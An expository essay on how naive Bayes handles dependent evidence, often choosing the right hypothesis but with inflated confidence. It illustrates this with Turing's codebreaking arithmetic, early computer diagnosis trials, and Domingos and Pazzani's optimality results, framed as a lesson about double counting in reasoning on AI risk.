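# Naive Bayes under dependent evidence: why it often picks the right hypothesis with too much confidence, and what this says about double counting in AI risk reasoning

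## How naive Bayes adds up evidence, and what counts as double counting

A naive Bayes classifier uses several items of evidence to choose between hypotheses. It scores each hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability (how probable it was before the evidence came in) by the probability of each item of evidence if that hypothesis were true, then chooses the one with the highest score. Rish, in *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier*, lists text classification, medical diagnosis and the management of computer systems among its uses. The word "naive" refers to the multiplication, which is correct only if the items of evidence are independent of one another once the hypothesis is fixed. Real evidence seldom meets this condition.

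When items of evidence overlap, the multiplication counts the shared information more than once. The classifier often still picks the right hypothesis, but its probabilities tend to be far too close to 0 or 1. People can make the same mistake, for instance when they reason about risks from artificial intelligence using arguments, forecasts and experiments that often depend on one another. Does this double counting mainly change which scenario they think is most likely, or how confident they become?

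### Odds, likelihood ratios and logarithms

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

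In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that was not typeset until 2015, Turing (2015) works through an example with figures he admits are probably wrong. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two thirds of the men who die of heart failure die in their beds, compared with a quarter of the men who die of something else, so the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%, that a man who died in his bed died of heart failure.

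Turing then adds that the man's father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6, a ratio of 2.4) and that the man's own bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20, a ratio of 10). The three ratios multiply to 64, which turns the prior odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

Codebreakers sometimes had to multiply thousands of such ratios, so Turing added their logarithms instead. His unit was the deciban, and adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The bed contributes 4.3 decibans, the father 3.8, the bedroom 10 and the prior odds minus 6. The total is 12.1 decibans, which is 16 to 1 again. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when a hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, positive when it is more likely true and negative when it is more likely false.

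For any number of hypotheses, and items of evidence E₁ to Eₙ, the naive Bayes score of a hypothesis Hᵢ is a product:

$$\text{score}(H_i) = P(H_i) \times P(E_1 \mid H_i) \times P(E_2 \mid H_i) \times \cdots \times P(E_n \mid H_i)$$

Here P(E₁ | Hᵢ) stands for the probability of the first item if Hᵢ is true. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, use the formula in this form. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities. Taking logarithms gives a sum:

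$$\log \text{score}(H_i) = \log P(H_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(E_j \mid H_i)$$

With only two possibilities, H and not-H, subtracting one sum from the other leaves the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(E_j \mid H)}{P(E_j \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

Naive Bayes is appealing largely because it requires so little information and computation. With twenty yes-or-no items of evidence, it needs twenty probabilities per hypothesis, plus the prior. An exact calculation would need the probability of every combination of items under each hypothesis, and there are more than a million combinations. The lecture notes *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier* point out that a program can keep the weights in a lookup table and make each prediction by adding a few of them.

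### Items that go together for a good reason

Two items of evidence are conditionally independent if, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and the same equation must hold with not-H in place of H. Turing explicitly requires both conditions.

This requirement still allows the items to be correlated overall. Course notes from McGill University give the example of spam, where finding a spelling error in an unlabelled e-mail should make someone more inclined to expect words in capitals, since spam tends to have both. In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, and spelling errors appear in 60% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail. Words in capitals appear at the same rates, independently of spelling errors within each kind of mail. Capitals then appear in 35% of all messages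 but in 53% of those with a spelling error, entirely because messages with spelling errors are mostly spam. Each feature has a likelihood ratio of 6 and the two together have a ratio of 36, so a filter can multiply the separate ratios without double counting.

Naive Bayes can double count evidence when the pieces remain dependent after the hypothesis is fixed. Langley and Sage give the example of symptoms that are more common in older patients whether or not they have the disease. One such symptom suggests that the patient is older, which makes a second more likely even without the disease. The second symptom therefore adds less evidence than its own likelihood ratio implies.

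Wheeler and Scheines give a similar example with witnesses in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*. Two people separately accuse Mrs White of killing Dr Black, which looks like strong evidence until the police learn that the second witness was nowhere near the scene and only repeated what the first had told her to say. Suppose guilt starts at even odds, and a witness accuses White with a probability of 60% if she is guilty and 20% if she is innocent. Two independent accusations raise the probability of guilt to 90%. An accusation and its copy leave it at 75%, the same as the first accusation alone. Yet both witnesses would accuse her 40% of the time if one copied the other, and only 20% of the time if they were independent. Agreement is therefore more common in the copied case but supports guilt less, because the support depends on what caused the witnesses to agree.

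Wheeler and Scheines measure this with focused correlation, which is how strongly the items are associated given the hypothesis, divided by how strongly they are associated overall. It is 0.80 for the independent pair and 0.67 for the copied one. When items are equally strong individually, a higher value means more support.

Pieces of evidence can also be dependent because the alternative hypothesis is vague. In a Vigenère cipher, one unknown key letter shifts every letter in a column by the same amount, and Turing weighs the theory that this key is B against the theory that it is any other letter. If the key is not B, it could be any of 25 letters. The first letter in the column makes some of these keys more likely than others, which changes the probabilities for the second letter. Turing still multiplies the evidence from each letter as if it were independent, and says that the independence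 is "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation". "Something else is going on" is a common alternative hypothesis outside codebreaking, and it can make evidence dependent in the same way.

### Five reports of one observation

A laboratory runs one test of a hypothesis that has a prior probability of 50%. The result is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Five newspapers report the result.

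Counting the result once gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A reader who treats each of the five articles as a separate test multiplies five 3s together and gets 243 to 1, or 99.6%. In Turing's units, the evidence is worth 4.8 decibans, but the reader has counted 23.9. The reader still favours the right hypothesis but puts the chance of being wrong at 1 in 244, when it is 1 in 4.

If five laboratories had each run an independent test and all got this result, 99.6% would be correct. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the reader has to know where the articles came from. The entry *screening off evidence* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes this relation. An observation screens off a report from a hypothesis when someone who already knows the observation learns nothing more about the hypothesis from the report.

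A repeated report can still add evidence if newspapers sometimes misreport results, because a second article makes it more likely that the laboratory really found what the first one described. But as long as the articles bear on the hypothesis only through that one test, no number of them can justify odds above 3 to 1.

Overlap is usually harder to see than it is with five articles about one test. From the 1950s into the 1970s, cell biologists gathered evidence for the mesosome, a supposed organelle inside bacteria. They saw it in samples prepared in several ways, under both electron and light microscopes, and, with a special stain, apparently in living cells. Most scientists came to regard it as an artefact, partly because of new ways of fixing bacteria. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) classes this case as "pseudorobustness", because the lines of evidence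 agreed and looked separate but were not independent.

Stegenga and Menon also warn that using different instruments, materials or theories doesn't guarantee conditional independence, which multiplying likelihood ratios requires. But they accept that some shared assumptions are harmless. For example, two experiments can safely both rely on wave optics, because nobody seriously doubts that theory. A shared assumption causes trouble when it has a real chance of being false, because its falsehood could then explain why the experiments agree.

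The remaining dependence is not always double counting. Suppose the hypothesis is that two coins always land the same way up, and the alternative is that they always land opposite ways. Either coin alone is no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1, but the two together show which hypothesis is true. Naive Bayes multiplies 1 by 1 and stays at the prior. It is far less confident than it should be because assuming independence discards the information in how the two results relate.

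The newspaper reader still favoured the right hypothesis partly because the prior odds were even. If the prior odds are instead 1 to 9, one test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the hypothesis's probability to 25%, so it is still probably false. Counting that same result five times raises the odds to 27 to 1 in favour, or 96%.

Evidence on the other side can have a similar effect, as Langley and Sage show with a simple case. The correct class is A when at least two of three features are present, and B otherwise. Naive Bayes can learn this rule, but if one feature is duplicated, it misjudges one of the eight possible combinations however many examples it is trained on. If all eight are equally common, each feature favours A by a ratio of 3 when present and B by the same ratio when absent. When the duplicated feature is present and the other two are absent, its two copies exactly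 cancel the other features, producing a tie where B should win. The reverse combination produces a tie where A should win. A classifier that always breaks ties the same way gets one of them wrong.

### Three meanings of being right

Researchers who say that a method "ranks well" or "is right" can mean different things. They may mean that it correctly orders the hypotheses for a single case from most to least probable. They may instead mean that it orders cases well, for example by giving patients with a disease higher scores than patients without it. The usual measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. They may also mean that the method is calibrated, so its stated probabilities match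 observed frequencies. Of all the cases to which a calibrated method gives a 70% probability of disease, about 70% have the disease.

These can occur separately even with two groups of patients. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 80% of group B have the disease. The table shows the probability of disease that each of four imaginary tests assigns to each group.

| Test | Group A | Group B | Order of hypotheses | Order of cases (AUC) | Calibration |
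|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | right | right (0.62) | wrong |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | right | wrong (0.38) | wrong |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | wrong | right (0.62) | wrong |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | right | none (0.50) | right |

Like the newspaper reader, Test 1 favors the correct hypothesis but with far too much confidence, and it also ranks the patients correctly. Test 3 ranks the patients as well as any test based only on their group could, but it rates the wrong diagnosis as more likely for every patient. Test 4 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the groups. If 40% of group A had the disease instead, a 60% probability for everyone would still be calibrated, but it would favor the wrong hypothesis for all of group A.

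The loss function used to score a method determines which of these errors shows up. Zero-one loss is 0 if the chosen hypothesis was right and 1 if it was wrong. Squared-error loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the true one. Domingos and Pazzani, who proved that naive Bayes can make the best possible choice under heavy dependence, give an example in which the true probability is 51% and the classifier assigns 99%. The classifier still picks the more probable hypothesis, so its zero-one loss is as low as possible, although the choice will be wrong 49% of the time. Its squared error is 0.48 squared, or about 0.23, whereas an estimate of 51% would have scored zero.

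A question that comes up only once, such as how the development of advanced AI will turn out, gives us no other cases to rank it against. We can still rank the hypotheses, but the stated probability may be poorly calibrated, meaning closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants, and a single outcome can't show this. If the laboratory's hypothesis turns out to be true, the reader who said 75% and the reader who said 99.6% will both have favoured the right answer. The only way to find out that the second reader was overconfident is to trace the five articles back to the one test.

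## Computer diagnosis, 1961 to 1984: good diagnoses and exaggerated probabilities

Doctors can check a diagnosis in a way that nobody can check a one-off forecast, because a surgeon often eventually sees the diseased organ and new patients keep coming. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues described a naive Bayes program for diagnosing congenital heart disease (heart defects present from birth) in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. They took the idea of treating diagnosis as a conditional probability problem from earlier work by Ledley and Lusted.

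The program chose among 33 categories, including a normal heart. A physician ticked findings on a list of 50, which covered the patient's age, complaints such as breathlessness, the timing and place of heart murmurs, and electrocardiogram readings. The computer multiplied each category's share of patients by the frequency of each finding in that category, then printed every diagnosis with a probability above 1%. The frequencies came from published studies and from 1,035 patients referred to the researchers' laboratory. When a defect was too rare to provide enough cases, the researchers estimated the frequencies from the defect's effects on the body.

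The program also counted absent findings. If 80% of patients with a defect have some finding, its absence multiplies the score for that defect by 0.2. This made a large difference for one adult patient who tired easily. Using only the findings he had, the program favoured tetralogy of Fallot, which combines a hole between the heart's lower chambers with a narrowed outlet to the lungs. With the absent findings included, it gave 83% to the narrowing without the hole and 11% to tetralogy. Surgery confirmed that he had only the narrowing. The 83% would have been 97% if he had not also reported breathlessness when lying flat.

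### Findings that come as a pair

Warner and colleagues understood that symptoms can be correlated across all patients simply because the same diseases cause them, and they accepted this. They wanted to exclude symptoms with a direct causal link between them, and any two that invariably occur together. Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, appeared in the same patients as severe cyanosis, the blue skin colour caused by a lack of oxygen in the blood, so they made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis. They warned that listing it separately would produce an "unreal increase in the probability" of diseases in which both are common, and a falsely low probability of these diseases when both are absent.

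Their own table of frequencies shows roughly how large the error could be. Pulmonary atresia, in which the passage from the heart to the lungs is blocked, accounts for 1.4% of the patients, and 90% of those who have it are severely cyanotic. One form of tetralogy accounts for 6.3%, and 30% of those patients are severely cyanotic. The prior odds of atresia against this form of tetralogy are therefore 2 to 9. Severe cyanosis multiplies them by 3, which gives 2 to 3, or a 40% probability of atresia. If clubbing had its own column with the same frequencies, the program would multiply by 3 again and reach 2 to 1, or 67%, so atresia would now come first. In a patient with neither sign, counting both absences would cut the probability of atresia from about 3% to less than half a percent.

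Findings can be dependent even when none causes another, so checking for direct causal links isn't enough. A single diagnosis covers mild and severe cases, and severity can make several findings more likely at once. The table lists breathlessness in 35% of patients with one type of atrial septal defect (a hole between the heart's upper chambers) and 1% of patients with normal hearts. It lists easy fatigue in 50% and 10%. The likelihood ratios are 35 and 5, so when a patient has both findings, the program multiplies the odds of this defect over a normal heart by 175.

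Suppose, as an extreme case, that every breathless patient in either group also tires easily. Fatigue then adds no information once the physician knows about the breathlessness, so the correct ratio for the two symptoms together is 35. With the table's prior probabilities, the program would give the defect a 99.3% probability against a normal heart, instead of the correct 96.6%. It would still choose the right diagnosis, but it would put the chance of being wrong at 0.7%, about a fifth of the correct 3.4%.

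Every frequency in the last example could be exactly right and 99.3% would still be too high, because the table doesn't show how often breathlessness and fatigue occur together. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability only if the findings are independent within each disease. Warner and colleagues nevertheless wrote that, with a correct table and accurate observations, "the calculated probabilities will be correct". On that view, a trial would test only the table, not the equation.

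### The program against the doctors

In the first results, from 36 cases, the program's most probable diagnosis matched the final diagnosis at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists who had the same information. In 1963, Toronto, Veasy and Warner reported a larger test in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*. Three physicians made 202 observations on 74 patients and, like the program, attached a probability to each diagnosis they listed. For each observation, the program used the findings that physician had ticked. Heart catheterisation, surgery or autopsy then established the correct diagnosis.

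| Physician | Observations | Correct diagnosis listed: physician | Correct diagnosis listed: program | Mean probability given to it: physician | Mean probability given to it: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's heart specialist | 56 | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 72 | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Third-year resident | 74 | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |
| All three | 202 | 88% | 90% | 61% | 62% |

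"Listed" means given a probability of at least 1%, which is a generous standard. The program's average probability for the correct diagnosis fell from 73% with the specialist's observations to 50% with the resident's, so the result depended heavily on who examined the patient. The resident also drew worse conclusions than the program did, since it listed the correct diagnosis more often than he did from the same notes. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) reported that the method was comparable in accuracy to an experienced specialist.

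In a better-known trial in 1971, Tim de Dombal and his colleagues tested a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. Hasman notes in a commentary on the trial that they chose this complaint because it is common, a handful of diseases account for nearly all cases, and an operation often reveals the cause. A registrar, a mid-level hospital doctor, recorded the symptoms and signs, and the researchers entered them into the computer without showing the clinical team the result.

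The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 242, or 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Much of the difference came from distinguishing appendicitis from pain with no apparent cause. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in 6 patients with unexplained pain, while the senior doctors identified 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27 such patients. The program failed for 25 patients, including 8 whose conditions were not on its list and 2 for whom the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter.

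Success in one hospital didn't guarantee it elsewhere. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for acute abdominal pain and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48% to 59% of cases and the amended version in 56% to 62%, while the clinicians stayed at 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing this complaint. These figures don't show how much of the error came from treating overlapping symptoms as independent and how much came from using frequencies that fit the patients badly.

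### How far to trust the percentages

The trials mostly counted correct diagnoses, which can't show whether the program was overconfident. The mean probability given to the correct diagnosis is more useful, but it doesn't test calibration either. To test calibration, researchers would also need to know how often the program gave a probability of 90% or more to a diagnosis that turned out to be wrong.

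Toronto and colleagues made one comparison that bears on calibration. For several diseases, they compared the program's average probability over all observations with the share that had the disease. The two figures were almost identical for pulmonary stenosis (8.6% against 8.7%), but the program underestimated the share of normal hearts (24.1% against 31.7%) and atrial septal defects (13.6% against 18.2%). Even an accurate average can hide individual probabilities that are far too extreme, because those that are too high for some patients cancel those that are too low for others.

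The diagnoses that the program failed to print are weak evidence that it was overconfident. In the worked example of the man who tired easily, the printed diagnoses added up to 97%, which left 3% for everything else. If that was typical, the correct diagnosis should have been missing from the printout about 3% of the time, but in the 1963 test it was missing in 10% of observations. This comparison relies on a single example, and a wrong tick or a poor estimate in the table could push the correct diagnosis below 1% just as overlapping symptoms could.

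The Leeds program, by contrast, can hardly have been overconfident on average. It gave the eventual diagnosis a mean probability of 84.7% over the 304 patients. Given that mean, the average probability of its top diagnosis was at most 92.9% across the 302 patients it could assess, even if it was 100% sure of every wrong diagnosis. Its top diagnosis was right for 92.4% of them. It may still have been too sure about some groups of patients and not sure enough about others. The symptoms may have overlapped only slightly, or some combinations of symptoms may have been stronger evidence than the program counted them as, as with the two coins whose joint result was worth more than the separate ones. The averages don't show which explanation is correct.

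### Counting symptoms in clusters

The most direct fix is to stop treating overlapping findings as separate. Warner and colleagues did this when they merged clubbing into severe cyanosis, and they treated other groups of findings as special cases. For instance, a patient belongs to only one age group, so the program used the frequency of that group and didn't count the absence of the other two as further evidence. In *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1968), Reale, Maccacaro and colleagues studied 1,184 patients and arranged 46 items into 25 sets of information.

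Norusis and Jacquez (1975), in *Diagnosis. II. Diagnostic models based on attribute clusters*, turned grouping into a general method. They put dependent symptoms into clusters, estimated the probability of each combination within a cluster, and multiplied across clusters. If breathlessness (B) and fatigue (F) form one cluster and a heart murmur (M) stands alone, the calculation for a disease D is:

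$$P(B, F, M \mid D) \approx P(B, F \mid D) \times P(M \mid D)$$

In the extreme case above, where breathless patients always tire easily, the cluster would contribute the correct ratio of 35 instead of 175. But clustering requires estimating more frequencies. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms grouped into ten pairs need 30 numbers per disease instead of 20, because each pair has four combinations and the frequency of the last follows from the other three.

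Norusis and Jacquez used simulated data to compare their clustering method with the independence model and with an "actuarial" model, which relies on how often whole combinations of symptoms occur. They found that clustering performed well and could improve on both other models, especially when the sample was small. But more detail may not always help. Warner and colleagues gave several defects an incidence of 0.1%, which would be about one of the 1,035 patients from their laboratory. Nobody can learn from one patient how often two symptoms occur together, and a badly estimated cluster may do more harm than the overlap it was meant to correct.

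Testing a model on the same patients used to estimate its probabilities also affects any comparison between simple and elaborate models, because it tends to favor the model with more numbers to fit. Bouckaert diagnosed 66 cases with and without the independence assumption, and also ran a version of the test that avoided this problem by estimating the probabilities for each case only from the other 65. Gammerman and Thatcher later studied abdominal pain again in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence*, estimating the probabilities of nine diagnostic groups from hospital records without treating the symptoms as independent. They noted that most computer diagnosis still assumed independence.

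Naive Bayes persisted partly because of its results. Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, reviewed what they called the folklore that a rule with a typically false assumption can be highly effective, and often more effective than sophisticated rules. They examined its record on real data and the theoretical explanations for its success. The medical examples suggest that a simple model can do well because it has fewer frequencies to get wrong, which can matter more for choosing a diagnosis than the evidence it counts twice.

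### Raising the product to a power

A cruder repair leaves the list of symptoms alone and weakens all of them together. It raises the product of the likelihoods to a power b between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(H_i) = P(H_i) \times \left[ P(E_1 \mid H_i) \times \cdots \times P(E_n \mid H_i) \right]^{b}$$

On the log-odds scale, this multiplies the total weight of the evidence by b and leaves the prior unchanged. For the five newspaper reports of one test, a power of one fifth turns 243 to 1 back into 3 to 1. The power can change which hypothesis is most probable, but only if the prior probabilities differ. If they are equal, it changes only how far ahead the most probable hypothesis is. For cyanosis and clubbing, a power of one half reduces the combined ratio from 9 to 3 and lowers the probability of pulmonary atresia from 67% to the correct 40%.

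A single power works less well when only some of the evidence overlaps. Suppose the same patient also squats to recover from exertion, which the heart table lists for 80% of patients with atresia and 40% of those with the form of tetralogy. If squatting is independent of the other signs, its ratio of 2 should count in full, which makes atresia the more likely diagnosis at 57%. Plain naive Bayes gives atresia 80%. A power of one half weakens the evidence from squatting as well as from the duplicated sign, so it gives atresia 49% and wrongly ranks tetralogy first. Getting 57% takes a power of about 0.62. Later researchers derived a formula for the power, and others adjusted the final probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes. But no single power can be exactly right both for this patient and for one whose only signs are cyanosis and clubbing.

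## Domingos and Pazzani, 1996 to 1997: the right choice from wrong probabilities

By the mid-1990s, researchers in machine learning faced the same puzzle as the doctors. They mostly used naive Bayes as a "straw man" to compare with more sophisticated programs, but it kept doing better than they expected. Attempts to improve it by allowing for dependence had mixed results. Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to explain both findings.

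Domingos and Pazzani (1996) wrote in *Beyond Independence* that the classifier "does not in fact assume" independence, and they called a one-page version *Simple Bayesian Classifiers Do Not Assume Independence*. This is a little too strong, because multiplying the probabilities does assume independence. They showed that the classifier can choose correctly even when the assumption is false, which is how they put it in their longer 1997 article.

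### Twenty-eight data sets

Earlier studies had tested naive Bayes on few data sets, so its good results might have been luck. The data might also have contained hardly any dependence, in which case naive Bayes should do well. To rule out both explanations, Domingos and Pazzani ran it on 28 public data sets, on subjects from breast cancer and credit to chess endgames, and compared it with three of the best programs of the time. C4.5 builds a decision tree, PEBLS compares a new case with stored examples, and CN2 learns if-then rules. For each data set, they trained the programs on a random two thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

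| | Naive Bayes | C4.5 | PEBLS | CN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 79.1% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Data sets on which naive Bayes did better / worse | | 19 / 9 | 16 / 11 | 20 / 8 |
| The same, counting only significant differences | | 12 / 8 | 12 / 6 | 16 / 6 |

The average lead is small, but the differences on individual data sets are large in both directions. Naive Bayes beat C4.5 by 91.3% to 78.1% on labour data and lost by 88.0% to 99.2% on chess endgames. On post-operative patients it scored 64.7%, below the 71.2% it would have scored by always guessing the most common outcome. Domingos and Pazzani warn that the 20 splits reuse the same cases, so the significance tests apply to these data sets and not to new data of the same kind.

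To find out how much dependence the data contained, they measured it for every pair of features. For two features A and B and a class C (the hypothesis to be chosen), the measure is:

$$D(A, B \mid C) = H(A \mid C) + H(B \mid C) - H(A, B \mid C)$$

H is the entropy, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a feature once the class is known. If A and B are independent within each class, their uncertainties add up and D is zero. Suppose instead that B is a copy of A, and that A is present in half the cases of each class. Each feature then has an uncertainty of one bit, and so does the pair, which makes D equal to 1. (The article's formula for H has joint probabilities where it needs conditional ones. This is probably a misprint, because D would then be well above zero even for independent features, and many of the reported values are too small for that.)

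The data sets had plenty of dependence between features. Domingos and Pazzani report D for 25 of the data sets, and in seven of these every feature had a D above 0.2 with at least one other feature. The next table shows the four data sets with the highest average D and the four with the lowest.

| Data set | Average D | Naive Bayes | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 0.491 | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Labour | 0.474 | 91.3% | 78.1% |
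| Iris | 0.469 | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Wine | 0.459 | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| Zoology | 0.021 | 94.4% | 89.6% |
| Splice junctions | 0.017 | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| Soybean | 0.016 | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Chess endgames | 0.015 | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Naive Bayes won on the four most dependent data sets, and it lost to C4.5 by the most on the least dependent one. Across all the data sets, average D explained 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's lead over C4.5 (an R² of 0.04). The R² was 0.0004 for its lead over PEBLS and 0.002 for its lead over CN2.

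So naive Bayes didn't do well merely because the features were independent. But these correlations don't show that dependence is harmless. D only measures dependence between pairs of features, so it misses dependence that appears only among three or more. Estimates of D from small samples also tend to be too high, because chance patterns look like dependence. And D is the same whether overlap pushes the classifier towards one hypothesis or largely cancels out, a difference that strongly affects which hypothesis the classifier picks.

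### One feature counted twice

Domingos and Pazzani next worked through a simple case of double counting. Their example has two equally common classes, + and −, and three features, A, B and C. B always has the same value as A, while C is independent of A. The correct procedure ignores B, but naive Bayes counts A twice.

Let p be the probability of + for someone who knows only A, and q the probability of + for someone who knows only C. Since the classes are equally common, the likelihood ratios are p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q). The correct choice is + when their product is above 1:

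$$pq > (1-p)(1-q)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p − q + pq. The pq on each side cancels, leaving:

$$q > 1 - p$$

Naive Bayes squares the ratio for A, so it chooses + when:

$$p^2 q > (1-p)^2 (1-q)$$

Collecting the terms in q gives its boundary:

$$q > \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

Suppose A makes + 70% likely. The correct procedure then chooses + whenever q is above 30%, but naive Bayes chooses + whenever q is above 15.5%. If q is 20%, the true probability of + is 37%, but naive Bayes gives 58% and so picks the wrong class. If q is 10% or 50%, naive Bayes picks the right class.

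The two rules differ only if A and C point in opposite directions and C is stronger than one copy of A but weaker than two. On a graph of q against p, these cases form two thin slivers between the two rules' decision boundaries. The boundaries meet at only three points (p, q), which are (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). Domingos and Pazzani point out that naive Bayes would be optimal only at those three points if it required independence, yet it makes the right choice everywhere outside the slivers.

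They call the slivers narrow but don't give their area. If p and q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, integration gives it:

$$\int_0^1 \left| (1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} \right| dp = \frac{\ln 2}{2} - \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.097$$

Naive Bayes therefore picks the wrong class in about 9.7% of the square. The same calculation gives 14.1% when A is counted three times. As the number of copies grows, A comes to determine the choice however strong C is, and the wrong share approaches 25%.

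In 75% of the square, naive Bayes picks the right class but gives it too high a probability. In another 15.3%, it picks the right class but gives it too low a probability, because C outweighs the evidence against it even when that evidence is counted twice. Someone who double counts is therefore usually overconfident, but not always. For example, when p is 70% and q is 10%, the correct probability of − is 79%, but naive Bayes gives it only 62%.

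The wrong choices are also fairly mild. When p is 70%, any class that naive Bayes wrongly rejects has a true probability between 50% and 70%. In general, the rejected class's true probability is never higher than the probability A alone would give the class that naive Bayes chose.

All these areas depend on the even spread, which is assumed for convenience. If A and C are always weak evidence, with p and q both close to 50%, the share of wrong choices for two copies rises to about 12.5%. But useful features tend to agree, and when A and C agree, the duplicate can't change the choice. The square also doesn't cover problems with dozens of features and several overlapping groups.

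### A theorem about choices

The general result needs three numbers for each case. Let t be the true probability of + given all the evidence, and let r and s be the scores naive Bayes gives to + and −. Domingos and Pazzani's first theorem is that naive Bayes makes the best possible choice for the case if and only if:

$$\left(t \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } r \ge s\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \left(t \le \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } r \le s\right)$$

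The proof is short. The best choice is the class that is truly more probable, and naive Bayes chooses the class with the higher score, so its choice is optimal exactly when these are the same class. The size of the gap between r and s doesn't matter, so reporting 51% as 99% doesn't increase zero-one loss. If a single piece of evidence raises the probability from 50% to 51%, someone would have to count it about 115 times to reach 99%.

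According to a footnote in the article, the theorem holds for any classifier that estimates r and s. It concerns the choice of class and isn't specific to naive Bayes or to dependent evidence.

Domingos and Pazzani then derive a corollary that sounds much more impressive. If every possible combination of t, r and s is a point in a cube, naive Bayes makes the best choice in half the volume of possible values. Its probabilities, by contrast, are exactly right only along a line through the cube. A line has no volume, which is how they come to say that the region where the probabilities are optimal is a "second-order infinitesimal fraction" of the region where the choice is. (If r and s are first divided by their sum, the line becomes a surface, but that has no volume either.)

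Being right in half the volume is not impressive, though. A rule that ignores the evidence and always answers + is right whenever t is at least one half, which is also half the volume. A rule that always picks the class naive Bayes rejects does equally well. The corollary treats t as unrelated to r and s, and on that assumption any rule that uses only r and s is right in half the volume.

The corollary shows that naive Bayes can succeed without independence for a wide range of values, and that this success doesn't rely on coincidence. It can't show that success is likely, because that depends on how often real dependence puts r and s in the wrong order. The computer scientist Harry Zhang later objected that the argument leaves this open.

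### When every condition must hold

Domingos and Pazzani could prove more for some kinds of problem. One is a conjunction, in which the answer is "yes" only if all n conditions hold. Suppose a vault opens only when all n keys are turned, and naive Bayes is trained on data in which every combination of turned and unturned keys appears equally often.

The vault opens in one combination out of 2ⁿ, and every key is turned in that one. Each key is turned in half of all the combinations, but one of these is the combination that opens the vault. Among the 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that leave it shut, a given key is therefore turned in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, which is always slightly less than half. When all the keys are turned, the two scores are:

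$$\text{score(open)} = \frac{1}{2^n}, \qquad \text{score(shut)} = \frac{2^n - 1}{2^n}\left(\frac{2^{n-1}-1}{2^n-1}\right)^{n} < \frac{1}{2^n}$$

When every key is turned, "open" scores higher. If any key is unturned, "open" scores zero, because an open vault never has an unturned key, and "shut" scores higher. Naive Bayes is therefore right every time, even though the keys are dependent when the vault is shut. With two keys, the second key is turned in one of the three shut combinations, but never when the first key is turned.

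In this example, naive Bayes is unexpectedly and extremely underconfident. With two turned keys the scores are 1/4 and 1/12, so it gives the vault a 75% chance of being open when the vault is certainly open. With three keys it gives 64%, and with ten it gives 50.3%. The proof guarantees the right answer but not a wide margin. As with the two coins, multiplying the separate ratios loses the information that the items provide together.

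The same proof works in reverse for disjunctions, where the answer is "yes" if at least one condition holds, as with a fire alarm that goes off when any of several sensors trips.

Both proofs assume that all combinations are equally common. Domingos and Pazzani argue that this assumption can be relaxed, and that naive Bayes will fail on a conjunction only if "yes" is very rare. They call this situation artificial, since the "yes" cases would hardly ever turn up and would barely affect accuracy.

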